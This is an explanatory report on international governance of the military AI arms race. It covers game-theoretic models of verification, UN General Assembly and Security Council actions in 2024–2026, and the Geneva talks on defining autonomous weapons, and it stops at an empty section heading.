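# Governing the AI arms race through international institutions: the roles of the UN, the IAEA and disarmament bodies

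## What is the AI arms race, and what can an international body do about it?

The AI arms race is the competition between states, above all the United States, China and Russia, to build artificial intelligence (AI) for military use and field it before their rivals. AI broadly means computing techniques that let machines do work that used to need human cognition, such as recognising what is in a picture, handling language or steering a vehicle. Armed forces want it for many jobs besides weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists the uses that governments named to the UN Secretary-General, including intelligence, logistics, cyber defence, training and peacekeeping.

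No treaty deals specifically with military AI. General international law still applies, including international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how parties to a conflict may fight. Member states affirmed this in the UN General Assembly resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), which also lists an arms race among the risks.

A guest interviewed by the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez prefers the term "adoption competition" to "arms race", because AI takes up only about 1% of the US defence budget and the harder contest is over which armed force can absorb the technology. This argument is fair about spending but weaker about how states behave. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), a study of the EU's AI law, argues that even a competition that falls short of an arms race can be a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make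 its rival less safe and prompt a response. Speed is the usual trigger. The Global Challenges Foundation observes that if one side's forces process information and react faster, adversaries feel pressure to match them, which leaves everyone less time for human judgement.

### Four things to govern

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. (UN documents usually say "lethal autonomous weapons systems".) A drone that a soldier launches towards a road, and that then strikes any vehicle matching a stored profile, is autonomous, but a drone that a pilot steers and fires over a radio link is not. The soldier may not know which vehicle the drone will hit, or when and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Such a weapon does not need AI, because a sensor and a fixed description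 of the target can be enough. Rules for these weapons would naturally apply to the attack itself. States could ban weapons that no commander could use lawfully, and limit the targets, area and duration of attacks with the rest.

A rule on autonomous weapons would not cover decision-support systems, which recommend targets or courses of action to a human who decides. Suppose one of these systems ranks two hundred suspected positions overnight, and an officer approves the whole list after spending a few seconds on each. Nobody has used an autonomous weapon, because a human authorised every strike, but the officer may have added nothing to the software's output. A useful rule would govern how much time and evidence the officer gets. Banning these systems would be harder to justify, because the same kind of software can warn of civilians near a target, a use described by the Belfer Center, a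 research centre at Harvard. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), battlefield platforms already assist with targeting in real time, and the rules devised for autonomous weapons do not address the opacity of modern AI.

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and communications through which a state receives warning of a nuclear attack and orders and releases its own weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* sets out the five functions into which US doctrine divides it: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces. A promise that a human will always take the launch decision covers only one of these. If software misread early-warning sensors and reported forty incoming missiles, the president would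 still decide, but with false information and only minutes to act. SIPRI (2025) lists early warning, intelligence, communications and delivery systems among the places where AI could be used, along with conventional weapons that could threaten an opponent's nuclear forces. Rules about telling soldiers from civilians do little to prevent a war from starting by mistake.

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is not a weapon. But a model that helps a bank find flaws in its own software can also help a military cyber unit find flaws in a rival's power grid. Rules on how attacks are conducted come too late, because the advantage comes from having the model. A limit would have to apply to development, for instance to compute, the processing power that developers use to train or run a model.

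The UN handles military and civilian AI separately, which makes frontier AI especially hard to place, since a commercial model with military value fits neither track neatly. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI leaves out the civilian domain. The scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI that the Assembly set up in 2025 cover only non-military uses, as Bruun and colleagues point out.

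### Why rivals build what both would rather forgo

The usual explanation of the arms race is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a game-theory benchmark, illustrates it with a defence minister bargaining with a rival over strike drones. If both sides keep to a limit, they preserve rough parity. If only one side builds, it gains a decisive advantage in the air. If both build, they end up in a costly and dangerous race. The table below gives the payoffs as numbers, with state A's first in each cell.

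| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by building. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. This can happen even if neither government is aggressive or mistaken.

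Signing an agreement does not by itself change the result, since each state would still gain by signing and then cheating. Detection can change the result if the other side responds to cheating by building too. Suppose it detects cheating with probability *p*. The cheating state then gets 1 with probability *p* and 4 otherwise, for an average of *p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*. Restraint gives it 3, so restraint is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 4 − 3*p*, that is, when *p* is at least one third.

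More generally, the threshold is the extra gain from undetected cheating (4 − 3) divided by what a cheater loses if caught (4 − 1). Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the same logic to a pause in frontier AI between two countries. With payoffs of 3.2 for a successful breakout, 2.5 for mutual restraint and 1.0 for a race, the threshold is about 32%. Both sets of payoffs are invented for illustration, so the similar results are not evidence that the real threshold is about one third.

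When *p* is one third, cheating stops being worthwhile on average, but a cheat still succeeds two times in three. A government that fears the worst case will want a much higher *p*, such as 0.9, which limits the chance of successful cheating to one in ten. The threat to respond must also be credible. It is credible in the table because the injured state gets 1 by building and 0 by waiting. If restarting a race were dangerous enough, the injured state might prefer to wait, and the threat would not deter cheating.

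### What the simple game leaves out

The game does not account for time, but in practice a finding is useful only if it arrives while the other side can still catch up. In Gan's worked example, the follower starts six months behind and both countries pause. A follower that secretly resumed work on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.74 months, because its stock of compute has kept growing. By then, inspectors must detect violations at about twice the original rate to deter cheating. At the monitoring costs Gan assumes, the agreement is no longer worth its cost to both countries after month 18.9.

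A breakout does not require secrecy. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises the case of a state that suddenly defects from an agreement that relies on verification alone. The other side may detect this at once (*p* = 1) and still be too late to recover.

The game also leaves out private firms. It treats each state as one decision-maker, but companies develop most frontier models. A government can keep its word and still not know what a company on its territory is training. Inspectors would need access to commercial sites, which would put trade secrets at risk as well as military ones. Each country would therefore need domestic laws to enforce an agreement between governments.

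Gan assumes that every finding of cheating is true. If inspectors instead wrongly accuse a complying state with probability *q*, and the agreement then collapses into a race, the payoff from restraint falls to 3 − 2*q* and the detection threshold rises to (1 + 2*q*)/3. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, inspectors must catch 40% of real cheating, up from a third with no false alarms. A more sensitive monitoring system may raise both *p* and *q*, so extra sensitivity does not always help.

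A deeper objection is that the prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong game, at least for artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every domain. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build it is a trust dilemma. The difference appears if we subtract 2 points from both states' payoffs in the table wherever either state builds, to represent the risk of a catastrophe that harms everyone. If the rival holds back, building now yields 2, less than the 3 from restraint. If the rival builds, building is still better than holding back, at −1 compared with −2. Mutual restraint and mutual building are now both stable, and which one results depends on whether each state trusts the other to hold back.

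*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) fits both games into one model. If states believe that losing control of the technology would be harmful enough, each does best to pause whatever its rival does. If they believe it would be less harmful, and especially if the rivals are closely matched, racing remains the only stable outcome. The model assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. The paper is a preprint co-written by staff of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, so its optimism deserves some caution. Still, it seems right that the outcome depends on perceived danger. This also suggests that the dilemma is harder to escape for strike drones, whose dangers fall mostly on the enemy and on civilians, than for a technology that both governments believe could ruin them.

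### What an international body can do

An international body can perform five functions, and each of them acts on a different part of the game.

An international body can give rivals a permanent forum for stating their intentions and asking questions, which matters most when the obstacle is mistrust. It can establish shared facts through scientific panels or common reporting, which changes what governments believe about the payoffs. It can also set rules that define what counts as cheating. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement, and it raises *p*. Enforcement penalizes cheating that is detected. If a body could impose a penalty worth 1 point on a state caught cheating, the threshold in the simple game would fall from one third to one quarter.

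Three legal features determine how far a body can perform these functions. The first is its mandate, the tasks and powers that states have given it in a founding treaty or by later decision. Officials cannot extend the mandate to cover a new technology unless states agree, and states may choose narrow wording. From 2024 to 2026, for instance, the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be legally binding.

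Under the consensus rule, a body adopts a decision only if no participating state objects, so a single state can block it. This differs from a unanimous vote because a state that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, traces the rule in the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva, to the UN General Assembly's first special session on disarmament. The Conference's rules of procedure apply it to all decisions. The Conference still completed the Chemical Weapons Convention under this rule in 1992, as the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will records.

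Wide support among states does not make a measure legally binding. A legally binding instrument, such as a treaty or a protocol to one, obliges only the states that join it. A political declaration states an intention and is not legally binding. Most General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, but the Security Council can make decisions that all UN members must carry out. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states backed an Assembly committee's call in October 2026 to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. It also reports that in November the parties to the weapons convention in Geneva, who decide by consensus, agreed only to two more years of work on a text whose legal status is undecided.

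The table gives the functions that each body holds within its own field. Only some of these fields include AI.

| Body | Functions it holds | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Forum; shared facts, through reports and panels; rule-making, mostly by recommendation | Majority; two thirds on important questions, including peace and security |
| UN Security Council | Forum; binding decisions; enforcement, including sanctions | Nine of 15 votes, with no veto by a permanent member (China, France, Russia, UK, US) |
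| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Forum; rule-making, through protocols on particular weapons | Consensus |
| Conference on Disarmament | Forum; rule-making, through treaty negotiation | Consensus |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Shared facts; safety standards; verification of nuclear material through safeguards | Board of Governors: majority on most questions, two thirds on some |
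| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Forum; shared facts; verification; limited enforcement, such as suspending a member's rights | Consensus if possible, otherwise two thirds on matters of substance |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Forum; rule-making at review conferences; no inspectorate | Consensus in practice |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty's Preparatory Commission | Shared facts, through a global sensor network; on-site inspections only once the treaty is in force | Consensus if possible, otherwise two thirds on matters of substance |

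No single body performs all five functions in full, and the widest gap is between finding a violation and punishing it. The IAEA's board can report a state to the Security Council, and so can the chemical weapons organisation in grave cases. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto Council action as permanent members. An international body could supply evidence against those three, but the penalty would have to come from a rival's own decision to build AI systems.

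## What can the General Assembly and the Security Council do?

The UN Charter gives the General Assembly and the Security Council general responsibility for peace and security. The Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, can mostly only make recommendations, while the Council can adopt decisions that bind every state unless a permanent member vetoes them.

### What the Charter allows

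Article 11 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly consider "the principles governing disarmament and the regulation of armaments" and make recommendations about them. Questions of peace and security need a two-thirds majority, but abstentions do not count, so a resolution on military AI passes if at least twice as many states vote for it as against it. Such resolutions have so far met this threshold without difficulty.

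The Assembly's decisions take full effect only inside the UN. It approves the budget, creates committees and panels, calls meetings and asks the Secretary-General for reports. It can also call a conference to negotiate a treaty. These powers are modest, but no single state can block their use, and the UN has used them for most of what it has done about AI.

The Council's stronger powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter, which lets it impose sanctions or authorise force once it has determined that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. Article 25 makes its decisions binding. A permanent member can veto a resolution on AI, or abstain if it dislikes the measure but does not want to block it. The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, including the choice of what to discuss, so one permanent member cannot on its own keep AI off the Council's agenda.

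Article 26 of the Charter also makes the Council responsible for formulating plans for "a system for the regulation of armaments", with help from the Military Staff Committee, which consists of the permanent members' chiefs of staff. The Council has never submitted such a plan to the UN's members. The article's wording does not exclude autonomous weapons, and a broad reading could include targeting software. But the Council would only be submitting a proposal, and the permanent members, who include the three main competitors in military AI, would draft it.

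### Resolution 1540 as a precedent

The Council has come closest to legislating on weapons with resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in April 2004. This was soon after a network was exposed through which the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology abroad. The main weapons treaties placed duties on states, and private suppliers could exploit gaps between national laws.

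Acting under Chapter VII, the Council ordered every state to close those gaps. States may not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors to make or acquire these weapons, and they must guard sensitive materials and control their export. A committee of the Council collects national reports on these measures and matches states that need help with states that offer it. The committee has no inspectors and no penalties of its own. In 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate for another ten years.

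Until the early 2000s, the Council had mostly given orders about particular crises. Resolution 1540 set a general rule with no end date and bound states without their ratification. India and Pakistan were among the governments that objected to the Council's 15 members legislating for all other states.

The resolution covered smugglers and terrorists because no permanent member had a reason to protect them. It defines a non-state actor as one that does not act under the lawful authority of any state. It did not restrict the five permanent members' nuclear arsenals. Like other states, the five had to control exports and punish traffickers, but they largely did so already, and the United States had called for the resolution.

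The Council could adopt a similar resolution on AI, requiring every state to punish private use of AI models to design biological weapons and to make developers protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Resolution 1540 already obliges states to forbid private groups to make biological weapons, whatever tools those groups use, so the main change would be the duties on developers. The precedent for those duties is weaker. In 2004 the Council could rely on treaties that had already singled out the weapons in question, but no treaty specifies which AI models are dangerous. The leading developers are also mostly American and Chinese companies, so the heaviest duties would fall on the industries of two states that could veto the resolution.

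Even if it passed, such a resolution would barely affect the arms race. It would keep some dangerous tools from third parties, but the armed forces of the United States, China and Russia would still have the same reasons to build military AI.

### How the Assembly took up military AI

The Assembly does its disarmament work in the First Committee, where all members vote on drafts before voting again in the full Assembly. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea introduced a draft there on military AI, which became resolution 79/239. In practice, the resolution had the Secretary-General collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. The United States voted for it and Russia voted against it.

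The resulting report, published in June 2025, drew on 49 submissions, of which only 31 came from states. A year earlier, 73 states had answered a similar request for views on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons than on the rest of military AI. The states that replied wanted more talks, on subjects including common definitions, transparency and the protection of international law. Some complained that initiatives outside the UN risked splitting up the work. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a dedicated process, open to all states, on AI in the military domain.

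In December 2025 the Assembly took a small step in that direction when it adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The main new element was a plan for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The Dutch delegate had told the First Committee that the sponsors wanted to go step by step and did not presume a fixed endpoint.

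The committee's secretary also read out the plan's costs, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. The total would be $77,600, with $65,700 for interpretation and documents, $9,500 for two officials' travel, and $2,400 for a sound technician and recording operator. The secretary warned that the UN could carry out the plan only if it had enough cash.

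### Why the United States and Russia voted no

Burundi, Israel and North Korea joined the United States and Russia in voting against the resolution. The American delegate said that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". She said the resolution risked leading to a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology and over American soldiers, which would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. She welcomed talks with other countries, but outside the UN. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) links the change since 2024 to President Donald Trump's stated aim of global dominance in AI.

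Russia's complaint was almost the opposite. Its delegate feared that the text would spread a purely Western standard through the UN, not that the UN would take control. He objected to the idea of "responsible use", and to the requirement that such use be human-centred, reliable and trustworthy, because international humanitarian law contains no such criteria. He also said that the sponsors exaggerated the risks, since AI in weapons could reduce errors, and that states could hold the discussion planned for Geneva in the UN Disarmament Commission, an existing advisory body, at no extra cost.

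The two did agree that human rights law did not belong in the text, as did India, which voted in favour. This matters for targeting because human rights law generally allows a state to kill only when strictly necessary to protect life, while humanitarian law lets soldiers attack enemy combatants who pose no immediate threat. If both apply in war, a military may have to meet a stricter test before it acts on a machine's recommendation.

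Some of the 167 states that voted yes had reservations about the text. Mexico disliked the term "responsible use" almost as much as Russia did, because states had never agreed on its meaning and the countries already using military AI were defining it for everyone else. It also wanted clear references to human control. Egypt, which also voted yes, thought the text should not treat the opportunities of military AI as equal to its dangers. Iran abstained in the committee, saying it was too early to claim that existing international law fully applies to AI.

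Still, few states were openly opposed. The committee voted separately on 14 paragraphs, and none drew more than four votes against, according to UN Transcripts. An Assembly majority of this kind is good evidence of what most governments want, but it is a poor basis for predicting what will happen to military AI, since two of the three leading competitors were among the five states that voted no.

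### The Geneva exchanges and the next resolution

UN members held exchanges on AI in the military domain on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that they were the first UN gathering of their kind and that the United States did not attend. Its absence was awkward because one of the main examples discussed was US forces' use of the Maven Smart System, software that helps to identify targets, during the air strikes on Iran between February and April 2026.

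Many of the governments and civil society groups present worried that faster decisions would lead to more civilian deaths and unintended escalation. Proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, and the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked them to consider what the Assembly should do in the autumn.

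The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) organised the meeting, and its mandate for the follow-up was limited to giving the First Committee "a written factual summary". Under that mandate, it can report that some states want a ban and that Russia does not, but it has no authority to choose between them. It mostly provides continuity by keeping the record and preparing the next meeting even when governments lose interest.

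The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva has more freedom, because it is autonomous and its researchers can recommend policies. It has drafted guidelines for governments that are writing national strategies on AI in defence, and in March 2025 it held a conference on AI, security and ethics for diplomats, technical experts and companies. This help probably matters most to governments without their own specialists, and the lack of specialists may be one reason so few governments answered the Secretary-General's request. But UNIDIR relies heavily on voluntary contributions and has no right to see what any military is building.

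When the First Committee returned to the subject in October 2026, countries' positions had barely changed. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, insisted on human control. Pakistan pointed out that armies were already using AI to identify targets. The United States said that the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence" in the military domain.

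The Dutch and South Korean text nevertheless passed for a third year, the Korean Culture and Information Service announced in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The announcement dates from early November, when drafts are normally still in committee, so the full Assembly presumably had yet to vote. The service listed "structured dialogue" among the announcement's keywords, which suggests that the sponsors want to turn a single meeting into a regular process. That would be a small advance, but it would not by itself give the UN any power to set limits.

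### The civilian track

The Assembly has done more to build institutions for civilian AI than for military AI. In August 2025 it agreed without a vote on the terms of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years and write reports on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Secretary-General chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, according to the Associated Press. The members include two Americans and two Chinese. The Global Dialogue is a series of meetings where governments, companies and others discuss topics such as open-source models, safety and the gap between rich and poor countries. The United States did not attend its launch in September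 2025.

The United States hardened its opposition when the Assembly appointed the panel's members early in 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to a Russian member. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She said her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also criticised the selection of members as opaque.

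The panel's reports bind nobody, so it is hard to see what authority it could take from anyone. Its more serious limitation is that it is not allowed to study military uses. It can presumably report that a new model finds flaws in software or gives dangerous help in biology, because civilians can use a model for both, but it cannot assess what an armed force does with the same model. Governments could therefore learn from the panel how fast frontier AI is advancing, which might change their view of the risks, but not how far their rivals have got in using it for military purposes.

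In November 2026 Russia tried to shape this track by submitting its own draft resolution to the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft supports the panel and the Dialogue, calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and warns against a monopoly by a few companies and states. It expressly excludes military uses, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The committee approved it on 24 November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). One English-language report gives the date as 25 November and the number of abstentions as 47. The full Assembly is due to vote in December.

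The arguments against the draft were mostly about process. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that Russia was trying to influence another UN digital process before states had discussed its substance, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Canada, Australia and New Zealand also had mainly procedural objections. The United States argued that the text favoured particular technologies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poor countries to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue.

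This was a much narrower win than the others in the table. Under the two-thirds rule for peace and security, Russia would have needed 91 of the 136 yes and no votes, but a simple majority should be enough because the draft concerns development.

| Text | For, against, abstaining | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 80/58 on military AI, December 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | Against | Against | Neither against nor abstaining |
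| Appointment of the scientific panel, early 2026 | 117, 2, 2 | Against | For | For |
| Russian draft on the panel and the Dialogue, in committee, November 2026 | 79, 57, 42 | Against | For | For |

The United States opposed all three texts. Russia supports a UN role only where military uses are excluded, which places no limits on its armed forces. In the Second Committee it promoted the UN as the central forum for AI, while its UN ambassador, again according to 72news.ru, saw no reason for further limits on military AI.

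### AI in the Security Council

The Security Council held formal meetings on AI in 2023 and 2024, initiated by the United Kingdom and then the United States. In September 2025, South Korea convened a larger debate with about 80 states and observers, but it was not meant to produce a decision.

On 23 September 2026 the Council heard from the heads of two leading American AI developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman asked governments to help make decisions that he thought companies in San Francisco should not make alone. The press accounts contain few details from him. He also said that no person, company or country should use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on others, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

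Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that Amodei made more specific requests, calling for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better evaluation and verification, and an international system for reporting serious safety incidents. He promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new system safe, but argued that the risks were too large for any one company to manage.

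Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, was less willing to accept the companies' account. He told the Council that "the race is not a law of nature" but the result of choices, including the companies' own, and he urged governments to set binding international rules. He is right that nobody forces a company to train a larger model, but companies that choose freely can still all end up worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma. This is an argument for outside rules, which both Bengio and Amodei want, though it does not excuse a company that uses the race as a reason to do nothing.

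The governments disagreed more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, opposed a global regulatory body. He wanted each government to build its own expertise and institutions, with international cooperation focused on sharing best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. According to CNews, he accused unnamed "major powers" of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, asked for an international framework. His British colleague, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave public safety to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

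China's call for rules deserves some scepticism, because the country that is behind has the most to gain if everyone slows down. Trump had told the UN that the United States was far ahead of China and meant to stay there, so the American refusal also fits its position in the race. This explanation does not work for Russia, which is behind both countries in frontier AI but still rejects binding limits on military use.

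Some of Amodei's requests look more achievable than the speeches suggest. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any method, and resolution 1540 covers private groups, so the rules on biological weapons mainly lack a way to check compliance. Testing standards could grow out of the shared best practices Kratsios favours, without a global regulator. Incident reporting is close to the emergency mechanisms Fu asked for. Verification is the hardest request because it requires states to open laboratories and data centres to outsiders, which neither Washington nor Beijing offered to do.

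The accounts of the session include no decision by the Council. Its main contribution so far has been to inform governments. In November, for example, a Microsoft executive told the Council that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered software weakness into a working attack, according to EconoTimes. This is useful, but any expert panel could do the same. Only the Council can make an agreement among the great powers binding on every other state, and they have no such agreement on AI yet.

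### Is the American objection sound?

The American argument about centralised control is weak if it is about what the UN has done. Resolution 80/58 led to a three-day meeting that cost less than $80,000, and the scientific panel writes reports. Neither the meeting nor the panel can stop an American company from training a model or an American officer from using one, and the United States can veto any binding measure in the Security Council.

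The objection makes more sense as a worry about where the process leads. Diplomats reuse the language of earlier resolutions, and phrases that states accept in a harmless text can reappear in a treaty. Mexico, which wants more regulation, gave a similar reason for abstaining on some paragraphs of resolution 80/58. It said that the first wording on a new subject could affect how states treat it later. If Mexico is right, states that oppose the process have good reason to resist it early.

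Lovelace's point about authoritarian influence also has some support. In the Second Committee, a text sponsored by Russia, Belarus and North Korea won a majority despite opposition from nearly all Western states. But this is a reason for governments to take part and argue, as the Europeans did, because those that stay away leave the drafting to others. The United States missed the June exchanges at which states discussed American targeting software.

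The United States would rather work with like-minded countries outside the UN. Such groups can move faster and agree on more demanding standards. But China and Russia are not like-minded, and an agreement among allies does little to reassure either side about the other. Direct talks between the rivals are a better alternative, and Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington the day after the Council met. Two governments can talk more frankly than 193, and they can trade concessions that the Assembly cannot offer.

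This is a strong argument against making the Assembly the place where the main competitors negotiate limits, but a universal forum can still be useful. Many countries that will buy military AI, or have it used against them, have no seat in talks between the United States and China. They also need a common source of facts, because most of them cannot test a frontier model. The UN can give them both a forum and shared information without regulating anyone.

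A bilateral agreement might eventually need the UN as well. If the United States and China agreed on safeguards to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, other countries could undercut the agreement by hosting developers who ignored it. The Security Council could then extend the safeguards to all states, as it did with export controls in 2004, but only if Russia, Britain and France did not veto the resolution.

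## Why have the Geneva disarmament forums not produced a treaty on autonomous weapons?

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and most of them now want a treaty. But the forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), works by consensus, so a few military powers that do not want binding limits on weapons they are building can block a treaty.

### How the Convention has made law before

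The Convention dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. Its main text is a framework, and the rules on particular weapons are in attached protocols. The first three covered fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. When a new weapon causes concern, the parties can add a protocol without reopening the others.

Members of the Geneva forums agreed in 1995 to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before such weapons had come into wide use. The ban was narrow, so armies could keep the lasers they used for measuring distances and guiding bombs, even if those lasers sometimes damaged a soldier's eyes by accident. Military powers gave up little, which made consensus easier to reach.

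In December 2002 the parties told a group of experts to negotiate an instrument on explosive remnants of war, the shells and bombs left unexploded after fighting ends. Less than a year later, in 2003, the parties adopted a binding protocol, which mainly deals with clearing these remnants and warning civilians about them.

The parties to the Convention last tightened the limits on using a weapon in 1996, when they revised the protocol on mines. They added another protocol in 2003, but it is about cleaning up after a war. The Guardian reported, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, that the Convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The 2003 protocol makes that wrong about new law in general, but it is defensible if it refers only to limits on use. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to set such limits, which is harder than agreeing on cleanup, and armies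 want these weapons much more than they wanted blinding lasers.

### From informal talks to a draft text

The parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts that all of them could join. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, but it struggled to go further. Pakistan's delegate recalled a 2023 session that ran past one in the morning, with the chair asking delegations whether they could live with each passage. "We ended up deleting almost everything from the report," he said, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

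Later that year the parties gave the group its mandate to formulate elements of an instrument. The group had three years, with ten days of meetings in each year. In 2024 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments. The draft moved delegations from general speeches to arguments about wording.

Support for negotiations grew as the draft improved. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*). By August 2026 the number had passed 70, including 66 parties to the Convention, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 were just over half of the Convention's 128 parties, which would have been enough to start negotiations if the Convention made decisions by majority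 vote instead of consensus.

Meanwhile, the Convention's routine business was getting harder to conduct. No regional group could find a chair for the parties' 2025 annual meeting until a month before it opened. The parties then cut the meeting from three days to one and dropped the general debate, as the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) shows.

### Which weapons does the definition cover?

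The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other technology that work together as one system and, with no person intervening, can identify a target, select it and engage it. The word "identify" was controversial because a weapon has to meet every condition in a definition, so each extra verb can exclude some weapons. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the chair added a paragraph to prevent this, but that some observers did not think it was enough.

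The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Shortly before, the chair read out how delegations had agreed to understand the definition, according to a United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. A system counts if it can choose its own targets within a category. Striking a specific group of targets that personnel have already picked out, such as a particular formation, is treated differently and apparently falls outside the definition.

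A loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead and circles until it dives on a target, illustrates the definition. If an operator sees a truck on the video feed and marks it for the munition to hit, the operator has chosen the target, so a munition that can only do this is not an autonomous weapon. If scouts find six tanks beside a farm and the commander sends a munition that can pick any one of them, the commander has chosen the group, so this also seems to fall outside the definition. But if the crew tells the munition to search a valley for anything that looks like a tank, the software decides which objects belong to the category, and the definition covers it.

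Many munitions could have software for all three tasks. Because capability is what counts, such a munition seems to be an autonomous weapon even when an operator marks every target. A government therefore could not avoid the rules by promising to leave the search mode switched off.

A missile-defence gun on a ship is also covered. In automatic mode, its radar detects an incoming missile and the gun fires before a sailor could react, without anyone having picked out that missile in advance. The gun's defensive purpose does not exempt it, because the group rejected a test based on purpose. A government might argue that a gun that shoots at missiles is not "lethal", but the chair left the explanation of that word out of the December 2025 draft, so it is hard to say whether this argument would succeed.

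Most navies would reject a general ban that used a definition this broad. The draft therefore had two tiers, prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest. The gun would be regulated, because its crew decides when to switch it on, knows roughly what it will fire at, and can switch it off. The munition searching the valley is a harder case, because its crew may not know whether the software can tell a tank from a tractor.

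### How much human control?

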